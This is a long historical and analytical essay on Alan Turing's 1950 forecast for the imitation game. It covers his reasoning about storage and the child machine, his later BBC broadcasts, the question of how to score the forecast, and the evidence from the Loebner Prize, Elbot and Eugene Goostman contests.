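# Alan Turing's 1950 prediction for the imitation game, and whether it came true

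## What Turing predicted and why he expected it

The imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test, is a typed question-and-answer game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

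The prediction was bold for 1950, when few computers existed. Turing worked at Manchester University, which had one of them. As late as June 1951, Maurice Wilkes, who ran the rival machine at Cambridge, told radio listeners that they could count the electronic digital calculating machines in operation on the fingers of one hand (Jones, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, 2004).

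### The rules of the game

Turing first described a version of the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so he may lie. Asked about his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same words. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter link between two rooms, so that the interrogator can't use tone of voice to tell them apart.

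A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman, and proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Later in the paper he restated it with a man playing B. In this three-party form of the game, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is which. The machine has to pass for the human, while the human tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses".

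Scholars disagree about the purpose of the game between the man and the woman. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, argues in his introduction to Turing's article that the game is part of the scoring, because the man's success at deception sets the standard for the machine. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's page *The Turing Test, 1950*, calls the game a bad analogy that distracts from the point. The dated forecast can be judged without settling this disagreement, because it includes its own figure.

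The interrogator may ask about nearly anything. Witnesses may boast as much as they like about their charms or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines: "I never could write poetry"), a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he later explained that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

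### The parts of the forecast

"About fifty years" from October 1950 is roughly the year 2000. Turing expected that by then it would "be possible" to programme such a computer, which is a slightly weaker claim than that somebody would have done it. People who score the forecast have to decide how much the difference matters.

Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A device with two positions has a capacity of 1, so the unit is the binary digit, or bit. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. At eight bits to the byte, the 10⁹ bits in his prediction come to about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, so Turing was imagining a store some 6,000 times larger.

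Turing did not define the "average" interrogator in 1950, or explain why he chose five minutes and 70 per cent. An interrogator who cannot tell the two witnesses apart and guesses will be right half the time. One who is right 70 per cent of the time still does clearly better than chance, and the machine needs to pass for the human in only three games out of ten. Copeland, in his notes to Turing's later broadcasts, points out that some commentators have reversed the figure. They reported Turing as predicting that computers would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time, which is a much stronger claim.

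### Storage, speed and programming

Turing's reasoning starts from a property of digital computers that he called universality. A digital computer moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another. Turing argued that any such computer can mimic any other machine that works this way, given enough storage, enough speed and the right programme. So if some digital computer can play the imitation game well, an existing design can too, with a bigger store, a suitable programme and perhaps a faster mechanism.

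Turing conceded that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, does not move in distinct steps, but he argued that a typed conversation would not expose the difference. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what a continuously varying calculating device will print when asked for the value of π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with sensible probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. He knew this showed that small physical differences can stay hidden, not that anybody could write the programme.

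Turing based his storage estimate on the brain, whose capacity contemporary estimates put between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower values. He also believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of the total, and that most of the rest probably holds visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play required more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is a tenth of the lowest brain estimate and half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A store of 10⁷ was already practicable in 1950, so engineers had fifty years to increase capacity a hundredfold.

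That part of the argument rests on a guess about the brain, which in turn depends on a guess about how much of the brain matters. The engineering part was reasonably safe. Hodges remarks on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that even 10¹⁰ bits now seems ridiculously low for computer storage, and that miniaturisation has gone far beyond anything Turing imagined.

Turing was even less worried about speed. The parts of the machines of his day that he regarded as analogues of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety against losses of speed elsewhere. He thought the machines probably didn't need to become any faster.

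The remaining task was programming, and Turing estimated the labour from his own rate of work, about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. That would fill the whole store by the end of the century, provided that, as Turing put it, "nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

The calculation agrees with Turing's date but is weak evidence for it, because he assumed the fifty years from the start. By the same arithmetic, six hundred workers would finish in five years. The calculation also assumes that the workers know what to write. Turing concluded only that some quicker method "seems desirable".

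### The child machine

Turing thought it would be quicker to teach the machine than to write the whole programme by hand. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed writing a programme that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, people might need to write only a short programme by hand and could teach the machine the rest.

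Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

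The teacher would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely. But Turing saw that this could only be part of the process, because the amount of information a pupil gets this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the teacher also needs a language for giving the machine orders and facts.

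The teacher of a learning machine will often know little about what is going on inside it, so the builders of a machine that succeeds at the game might be unable to explain how it works. A machine that has learned its behaviour will also tend to make mistakes naturally, so nobody has to teach it to make mistakes as a human would.

The child machine is weak evidence for a date, though. Turing assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child, and he didn't estimate how long it would take to find a good one. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. In a radio discussion in January 1952, he described teaching a machine a simple operation and said it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

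Turing told his readers that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in other people's views. Much of the paper replies to objections, including that thinking requires a soul, that machines can never do anything new, and that mathematical logic sets limits on them. Even if every reply succeeds, the replies show only that a machine could play the game well and give no reason to expect one by 2000. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. In the meantime, he defended publishing the forecast as a conjecture because conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

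### The broadcasts of 1951 and 1952

Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio. The first talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", aired on 15 May 1951, with a repeat on 3 July. No recording survives, according to Jones, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own typescript do. In the talk, Turing said it was "probable" that at the end of the century a programmed machine could answer typed questions so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying.

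Turing kept the date from the paper but changed the standard. He gave no percentage or time limit, and "extremely difficult to guess" sounds harder to achieve than a 30 per cent rate of error. He was no surer how to get there. He said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to put on it. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was plenty of room for others.

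Turing gave a much later date in the second broadcast. *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) was a discussion that the BBC transmitted on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing spoke with the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, who had largely initiated the Manchester computer project. Turing changed the rules of the game by replacing the single interrogator with a jury whose members "should not be expert about machines". Each jury judges many times, questioning one witness at a time. The witness is sometimes a man, so the jury cannot safely answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, and it may use tricks such as pausing before it replies or making spelling mistakes.

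Copeland thinks this two-party game is the worse design, because jurors determined not to be fooled start calling humans machines. At a contest in January 2000, judges mistook humans for machines ten times and never took a computer for a human.

Newman then said that he would like to be at the match, and perhaps to make up some of the questions, but that he expected it to be a long time off if the machine was to stand any chance "with no questions barred". The typescript gives Turing's reply as "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." The BBC marked the script as not checked against the broadcast, and Hodges reports that nobody kept a recording, so the words on air may have differed slightly.

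Turing could consistently have believed in both 2000, the date he gave in 1950, and 2052, a hundred years from his 1952 exchange with Newman, because the two dates concerned different tests. Newman asked about a match with no time limit, in which he himself, a mathematician who knew computers well, might set some of the questions. In 1950 the interrogator was an average person with five minutes, who could still be right in seven games out of ten. A machine might manage the 1950 task decades before it could withstand long questioning by Newman. Copeland proposes that the later date also required more of the machine, which jurors would have to misjudge as often as they misjudge a man imitating a woman. That is a reconstruction, and nothing in the exchange states it.

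Some of the gap may still reflect a change of mind. In 1950 Turing thought existing speeds were sufficient. In the 1952 discussion, Newman objected that some programmes would run for thousands of millions of years, and Turing answered that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this "time factor". He was encouraged that brains manage these things in a reasonable time. He made his reply to Newman in conversation and set no pass mark, so it cannot replace the printed forecast.

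### The companion prediction

Turing made a second prediction directly after the 70 per cent forecast. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he believed that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

In Turing's own day, people who spoke of machines thinking could expect to be contradicted. Jefferson had said in 1949 that when we hear that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". Martin Armstrong, who wrote the only review of the 1951 talk that Jones could find, complained in the BBC's magazine *The Listener* that the whole idea rested on a misuse of words.

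Surveys suggest that usage has since changed a great deal, though later than Turing expected. In American surveys by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, the perception that current AIs can think analytically was still rising significantly between 2021 and 2023. In a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, which YouGov reported in *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33 per cent said AI thinks better than the average person, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same. Altogether, 87 per cent were willing to rank a machine's thinking against a person's.

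The figure probably makes the prediction look somewhat more accurate than it was. The pollsters assumed in their question that AI thinks, so respondents who disagreed had no obvious way to say so, and the headline result does not separate educated opinion from the rest. The poll is good evidence that by 2026 one could speak of machines thinking and be understood without explanation. It did not test the stricter condition that one could do so among educated people without expecting to be contradicted.

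## How to decide whether the prediction came true

Turing's forecast has a date and a number, but two people could still score it differently from the same results if they haven't first agreed on what counts as success.

### Which number counts

Researchers score the game in three ways, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Some use the threshold in Turing's forecast, under which interrogators may be right at most 70 per cent of the time, so in a three-party game the machine must win at least 30 per cent of the time. Others use a 50 per cent threshold, which requires that interrogators do no better than guessing. A third group uses Turing's own question and compares the machine's success rate with the man's in the game between a man and a woman.

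The 70 per cent threshold is the right one for scoring the forecast, because it is the number Turing gave. The other two standards concern whether a machine has passed his test. If interrogators identified a machine 65 per cent of the time, Turing's forecast would be correct, but the machine would still fail the 50 per cent criterion.

The game between the man and the woman is probably a much higher standard than the forecast. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran 37 such games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 28 to 59 per cent. In that sample they did no better than guessing, so a machine that matched the men would also meet the 50 per cent criterion, or come close to it.

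Many people have nevertheless treated the forecast as the pass mark. The philosopher James Moor wrote of Turing's test "being passed at the 70% level" in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, referred to "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". Four years later they organised a contest in London, and the University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), said that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. Copeland replied in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that Shah and Warwick had confused a prediction about the year 2000 with a criterion for passing.

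Copeland reads the text correctly, since Turing never called 30 per cent a pass. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Diane Proudfoot, one of Temtsin's co-authors, can therefore call it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the start of this century. His forecast for that date was of a weaker performance.

Sources disagree about how much weaker the forecast is. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that it concerns a much simpler test than Turing's own. He adds that one could well argue that ELIZA, a rule-based chat program of the 1960s, fulfilled it some thirty-five years early. That seems too generous to ELIZA, because a program has to survive questions over repeated trials from someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of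 Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, fooling ordinary observers who are off their guard is not enough.

Some reports also got the numbers wrong. In 1999 *Loebner competition to test computers*, in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, reported that Turing gave an interrogator only a 30 per cent chance of telling computer from human correctly. That would be worse than guessing, and the interrogator could improve by reversing every verdict. The website Future Timeline (2014) gave the storage as 10 gigabytes, eighty times Turing's figure.

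### Two witnesses or one

Turing's prediction is about "the imitation game", which in 1950 had three players. He mentioned a version without the second witness in the same paper, but only to compare it with an oral exam that checks whether a student really understands something. The result of a three-player test is therefore the most direct evidence.

Two-party games are easier to run, but they measure something slightly different because the interrogator has no human witness to compare with the machine. In *Turing Test*, a review of the first fifty years of debate, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman think the lack of a comparison is sure to affect the verdict, but they leave open whether it helps or hurts the machine. They also think Turing wanted the comparison, since he could otherwise have described a game for two.

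In a two-party game, the share of machines that interrogators judge human also depends partly on how willing they are to call anybody human. If interrogators are as determined not to be fooled as Copeland feared, and always answer "machine", even a perfect imitation never wins. An interrogator who always answers "human" would give even ELIZA a perfect score. Neither habit can affect a three-party game in this way, because the interrogator has to call one witness human and the other a machine. So "judged human 30 per cent of the time" in a two-party game is not comparable to Turing's 70 per cent without a correction.

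### Must the machine imitate a woman?

Because the machine in Turing's opening game replaces a man who pretends to be a woman, some philosophers conclude that the machine should pretend to be a woman too. Sterrett's *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence* (2000) argued that Turing's paper contains two tests that can give different results. In the first, the machine takes the man's part and does well if it deceives interrogators as often as he does, but it doesn't have to resemble him. In the second, now standard, it tries to pass for a human being. Sterrett prefers the first test because it rewards resourcefulness and a critical attitude to one's own habits, since a man who pretends to be a woman can't simply answer as he normally would. Saul Traiger's *Making the right identification in the Turing test* (2000) also rejected the standard reading in favour of a test based on the opening game.

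In his introduction to Turing's article, Copeland finds it unlikely that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman. He points to the later restatement, in which a man plays B, and to the broadcasts. In 1951 Turing asked whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said that the machine must try to pretend to be a man. Saygin and colleagues find the 1950 text ambiguous, since Turing never says that the players' aims have changed when a man replaces the woman. But they note that people would not typically ask his sample questions, on poetry, arithmetic and chess, to find out someone's gender.

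The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In 2020 Sterrett wrote that she had never made a historical claim about what Turing meant, and that other authors had attributed to her the opposite of what she said. She also found it very plausible that Turing used "man" for a human player of either gender.

The order of Turing's paper favours the standard reading of the forecast, however one interprets the opening game. Turing ended one section with the version in which a man plays B. At the start of the next, he called that version "the more accurate form of the question" and gave the forecast as his answer. A scorer can therefore reasonably accept games in which the machine tries to pass for a human of any gender.

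### The average interrogator and the five minutes

An "average interrogator" could mean a person of ordinary skill, or "average" could refer to the result across many interrogators of differing skill. A study that recruits a broad mix of people and pools their verdicts comes close to satisfying both readings. A panel of computer scientists satisfies neither. Turing did not rule out experts until 1952, but it is hard to see an expert on chat programs as an average interrogator. Fooling experts is more than the forecast requires, so a machine that fails to fool them might still have met it.

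Temtsin and colleagues followed the 1952 rule and excluded students and staff in computer science and philosophy from their games with a computer. The participants in those games were 22 years old on average and came from one university community, so they were not experts but were hardly average either. The date also matters, because most people in 2000 had little experience of talking to machines and an average interrogator in 2026 probably has much more. A program that would have met the threshold in 2000 could therefore miss it now.

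Turing's phrase "five minutes of questioning" could mean five minutes in total or five with each witness. The organisers of the 2014 contest gave each judge five minutes for a human and a machine together, or about two and a half minutes for each. This is probably the more natural reading, since Turing describes one interrogator who questions two witnesses and then gives one verdict. But it makes the conversation very short. In Turing's sample questions, the witness pauses for a total of 45 seconds over the sum and the chess problem, which is nearly a third of the machine's time.

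Temtsin and colleagues object to such time limits because a program can use up the time with long answers and so face fewer questions. When they let interrogators question a computer and a human for as long as they liked, the games lasted about 14 minutes on average. Only four ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all four. The length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy, but the interrogators chose when to stop, so we can't tell from this how they would have done if they had been cut off at five minutes.

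The objection is a good one against anyone who claims that a machine has passed Turing's test, for which he set no time limit. It has little force against scoring the forecast, which is explicitly for five minutes of questioning. Success in a longer game should count in Turing's favour, because more questions ought to make the machine's task harder, but failure there leaves the forecast undecided.

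### What "possible" requires

Turing predicted only that a computer could play this well by about 2000, so one convincing success by then would have confirmed the prediction. A failed contest shows only that the programs entered could not do it, since someone else might have written a better one.

This matters because the best researchers may not have been trying to pass the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on all sides conceded that entrants to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, designed their programs to win the minor prize for the year's best competitor, with no thought of passing the test.

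If this excuse covered every failure, the forecast could never have been wrong. And if "possible" meant only that a suitable programme existed in principle, as a string of digits nobody had found, then it was just as possible in 1950 for any machine with enough storage, and the fifty years would mean nothing. It seems fairer to ask whether people with the knowledge and equipment of 2000 could have succeeded if they had made a serious attempt. By that test, contest failures are some evidence against Turing, and the state of research outside the contests is better evidence. Moor cited both the result of the contest in 2000 and the lack of any serious competitors in prospect when he judged the forecast wrong. The lack of competitors would be ambiguous on its own, since researchers may stay away because they are not interested or because they don't know how to do it.

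### The size of the machine

Turing's predicted storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits, about 125 megabytes, was close to the working memory of home computers sold in 2000, which commonly had 64 or 128 megabytes. Their hard disks, which held several gigabytes, also count because Turing included the magnetic tracks when he added up the capacity of the Manchester machine. Saygin and colleagues wrote in 2000 that memory and speed unimaginable in 1950 had become a reality, but that the prediction about the game was "still a challenge".

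Large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, are far bigger. Temtsin and colleagues list LLaMA-3.1-405B among the models that researchers have tested at the game. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's figure. At the same precision, 10⁹ bits would hold only about 62 million parameters.

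A system as large as LLaMA-3.1-405B does not fulfil the forecast as worded, because it uses far more storage than any reasonable reading of "about 10⁹" allows. But the storage figure was Turing's estimate of what the task would need, and most people who ask whether he was right want to know about the conversation, so it makes sense to score the two separately. If a huge model meets the 70 per cent threshold, Turing was right that a digital computer could do it. The result doesn't support his storage estimate, but it doesn't refute it either, because a much smaller program might also meet the threshold.

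### How many games are enough

A win rate from a handful of games can easily be misleading. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of verdicts. For a win rate near 30 per cent, the margin is about 26 percentage points either way with 12 verdicts and about 16 with 30. A margin of 5 points requires about 320 verdicts. The formula is only approximate for very small samples, and it assumes that the verdicts are independent, so ten verdicts from one person provide less information than one each from ten people.

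*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a small sample can establish. The researchers built a system to impersonate one member of their team and had it compete against that person's friends, who tried to do the same. Interrogators preferred the system in 7 of 10 rounds, but the researchers calculated that a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about a third of the time.

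When several programs compete, organisers naturally announce the best score, which may also pass the threshold by luck. If five programs each have a true win rate of 20 per cent and each receives 30 independent verdicts, the chance that at least one scores above the 30 per cent threshold is about 27 per cent.

### Converting two-party results

A two-party result can give a rough idea of how a machine would do in Turing's three-party game. The conversion here uses a standard model from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. It is a new calculation, not a published finding about any machine.

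A simple model assumes that each witness gives the interrogator an impression of humanness, which varies between conversations along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The curves for humans and the machine have the same width, but the human average is higher. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). In a two-party game, interrogators answer "human" whenever the impression exceeds their own cut-off.

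The calculation needs two functions. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent. The function z does the reverse and turns a share into a position on the curve, so z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(66 per cent) is about 0.41. If H is the share of humans that interrogators judge human, and F the share of machines, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The cut-off drops out, because a suspicious interrogator lowers both terms by the same amount. In a three-party game the interrogator simply picks whichever witness seems more human. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives:

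expected identification rate = Φ(d′/√2)

Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test in which interrogators judged humans to be human 66 per cent of the time and the best version of the language model GPT-4 to be human about 50 per cent of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.41 and an expected identification rate of about 61 per cent, which is low enough to meet the 70 per cent threshold but not the 50 per cent criterion.

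Turing's threshold corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. If interrogators accept 66 per cent of humans as human, they must accept a machine about 37 per cent of the time for it to meet the threshold. If they accepted it only 30 per cent of the time, the supposed pass mark, they would be expected to identify it correctly about 75 per cent of the time, and it would miss the threshold. If interrogators accepted 90 per cent of humans, they would have to accept the machine about 71 per cent of the time.

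These figures depend on the two curves being normal and equally wide, and on the same interrogators making the same effort in both games. Results in real games could be higher or lower. Seeing two witnesses side by side may expose differences that an interrogator would otherwise miss, but dividing five minutes between them leaves less time to find any. A converted figure of 61 per cent is reasonable evidence that a machine would meet the threshold, but 69 per cent is too close to the threshold to tell.

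## The contests of 1991 to 2019 and the verdict that Turing was too optimistic

The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs held every year from 1991 to 2019, was the closest thing to the experiment that Turing wanted done at the end of the century.

### How the Loebner Prize worked

Hugh Loebner, an American manufacturer of portable dance floors, thought of the contest in the early 1980s while planning his own conversational program. He wrote in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he realised he would have nowhere to prove it even if he succeeded. He later worked with Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, which organised the first contest. Loebner insisted that the contest take place every year and that the organisers award a prize each time, provided there was at least one entry.

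The annual prize was a bronze medal and, in most years, a few thousand dollars for the program that the judges (the contest's word for interrogators) found most human. Loebner also offered a silver medal with $25,000 for passing a typed test, and a gold medal with $100,000 for a program that could also handle sound and pictures. Nobody ever won either. This is weak evidence against Turing, because the silver medal required a program to fool half the judges, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), and Turing predicted only three in ten. We need the judges' actual verdicts to score his forecast.

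The format also changed several times. At first each witness discussed a single topic, but the organisers dropped this restriction in the mid-1990s. In 2003 judges had five minutes with each witness. From 2004 to 2007 they questioned a program and a human as a pair for twenty minutes or more. In 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes for the pair, and these were the only finals that combined Turing's three players with his five minutes. From 2010 judges had twenty-five minutes for the pair. At the last contest, in 2019, members of the public chatted with programs that they knew were programs, so it did not test Turing's forecast.

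### The first contest and its critics

The 1991 contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November. Shieber (1994), who had served as a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose ten people with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge typed to every witness in turn, ranked them all from least to most human, and drew a line across the ranking to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans. The rules forbade "trickery or guile", so a judge could not, for example, type gibberish to see whether a program would repeat it.

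Equipment failures cut the number of human witnesses from the planned four to two, alongside six programs, and shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all the programs, but five of the ten judges classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. The *San Jose Mercury News* ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel".

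The program did less well in the rankings than in the headline result. A judge who ranks a program against a human is in effect choosing between them, as in the three-party game. Epstein noted that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person also ranked it above one or both of the real people. That gives it three to six wins in twenty pairings, or 15 to 30 per cent, unless another judge also ranked it above a human. The missing witnesses also helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and exactly two were left, so any judge who took a human for a machine also had to take a machine for a human. Judges took Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a machine three times, and at least one thought that no human could know so much about him.

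The topic rule helped Weintraub even more. He chose "whimsical conversation", a style rather than a topic, so nonsense from his program fit the description. Shieber called this PARRY's finesse, after an earlier program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, probably because people expect a paranoid patient to give irrelevant answers.

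Shieber's main objection was that the prize had come too early. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. Nobody could invent the aerofoil in a year, so the first winner would have large springs on his shoes and the next would have larger ones. When Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, Shieber wrote that bigger springs had prevailed. Loebner replied that an annual prize leaves time for long-term work, because there is always another contest to enter. He added that work on springs might have been useful anyway, citing Mozart's 1781 complaint about how sore the mail coach to Vienna had left him.

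In 1995 Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to the first person who could get Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize". Loebner replied that he would stop only when somebody won the gold medal, so Minsky would owe the winner $100, which made him a cosponsor. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), Loebner kept listing him as one. By then the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, had resigned along with its other members because Loebner rejected their proposed reforms.

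Some of the standard complaints about the contest do little to weaken it as a test of Turing's forecast. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) lists the complaints that the prize put deception ahead of intelligence and relied on untrained judges who decided quickly. But Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator who has five minutes and a machine that is trying to deceive. Shieber's objection is more serious, because it means that year-to-year scores were a poor guide to progress in research. It doesn't support the forecast, though, because if the contest of 1991 was as premature as a flying prize in 1492, then conversation was still a very long way off nine years before Turing's date.

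### Dartmouth, January 2000

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, brought the contest there in January 2000 because Turing had made his prediction for that year. He told The Dartmouth that the prediction was his main interest in the prize.

Six programs and four humans took part. Each conversation lasted about fifteen minutes, and afterwards the judges ranked all ten witnesses from most to least human. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest*, the judges were 91 per cent accurate after five minutes and 93 per cent accurate after fifteen. At least one judge mistook three of the four humans for a computer.

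The newspaper didn't explain what the percentages count, which matters because Turing's 70 per cent refers to a choice between two witnesses. They can't refer to the programs alone, because in Copeland's tally all ten mistakes were humans taken for machines. One reconstruction that fits both reports is that the percentages cover all the verdicts on single witnesses, human and machine alike. Ten mistakes at an error rate of 7 to 9 per cent would then imply roughly 110 to 140 verdicts, which is what eleven to fourteen judges would produce with ten witnesses each.

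If so, the 91 per cent figure makes the programs look better than they were, because all the errors were about people. Eleven judges would have given 66 verdicts on programs. With no successes in 66 attempts, the programs' true rate of passing as human was probably below about 5 per cent. The judges accepted the humans about 77 per cent of the time. At those rates, judges in a three-party game would be expected to identify the human correctly about 95 per cent of the time or more. This conversion is rough, but no plausible correction would bring the programs near Turing's threshold of 70 per cent.

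The programs often missed the point of a question, according to Moor, which helped the judges identify them. One especially effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down, which a person can answer by picturing it. The winner, Richard Wallace's ALICE, chose from a very long list of prepared answers. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) described it as "Eliza on steroids" and noted that it did not remember what the judge had said from one exchange to the next.

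Moor thought it would be "a long, long time" before any program could fool someone after five minutes of conversation. In his paper the next year, he counted Turing's prediction as disconfirmed.

### The contests of 2003 and 2008

The programs did no better at Guildford in England in 2003. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reported that nine judges spent five minutes with each of ten programs and two humans, which is more time per witness than Turing's wording probably implies. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this contest because ten of the twelve witnesses were programs, so a judge who called every witness a machine would have been right 83 per cent of the time.

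The final at the University of Reading in October 2008 is much better evidence. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, organised the contest with Huma Shah. They used one-to-one conversations in the preliminary round and Turing's three-party arrangement in the final, where each judge questioned a program and a human side by side for five minutes. The best program, Elbot, fooled 3 of its 12 judges. Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?*, by a participant in the following year's contest, described this as the closest programs had come to Turing's figure. All five finalists fooled at least one judge, according to Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*.

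So Moor's "long, long time" before a program fooled anyone had lasted less than nine years. Elbot's three out of twelve is 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 9 to 53 per cent, so the result doesn't show whether Elbot met Turing's threshold. A program with a true win rate of exactly 30 per cent would score three or fewer out of twelve about half the time. The usual summary, that Elbot just missed, therefore rests too heavily on one judge's verdict. Elbot might have been good enough, or it might have been the luckiest of five weak programs.

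### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman was a program by Vladimir Veselov and his team that played a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English. In a contest at Bletchley Park in 2012, it convinced 29 per cent of judges. Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 33 per cent. The organisers, again Warwick and Shah, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

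Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, describe how they ran the London tests. Thirty judges each played five games, one with each of five programs and a different human witness every time, for a total of 150 games, 30 per program. The judges could ask about anything as long as they were courteous. The organisers argued that this was the largest experiment of its kind, that independent adjudicators had watched it, and that the side-by-side format is harder for a machine than one in which judges question one witness at a time.

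This is a reasonable design for testing the forecast. Copeland's objection to the organisers' 30 per cent pass mark defeats the claim that Goostman passed the Turing test, but it leaves open whether Goostman did what Turing predicted for 2000.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Thirty-three per cent of 30 judges is about 10 people, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 51 per cent. A program with a true rate of 25 per cent would fool ten or more judges about one time in five, and Goostman was the best of five entrants, which makes a lucky score more likely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Oppy and David Dowe compare the result with Weintraub's 50 per cent in 1991 and an even higher score for the program Cleverbot in 2011. They consider all three trials too small to show how an average interrogator would do. In London in 2014, no judge classified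 Cleverbot as human, which supports their view.

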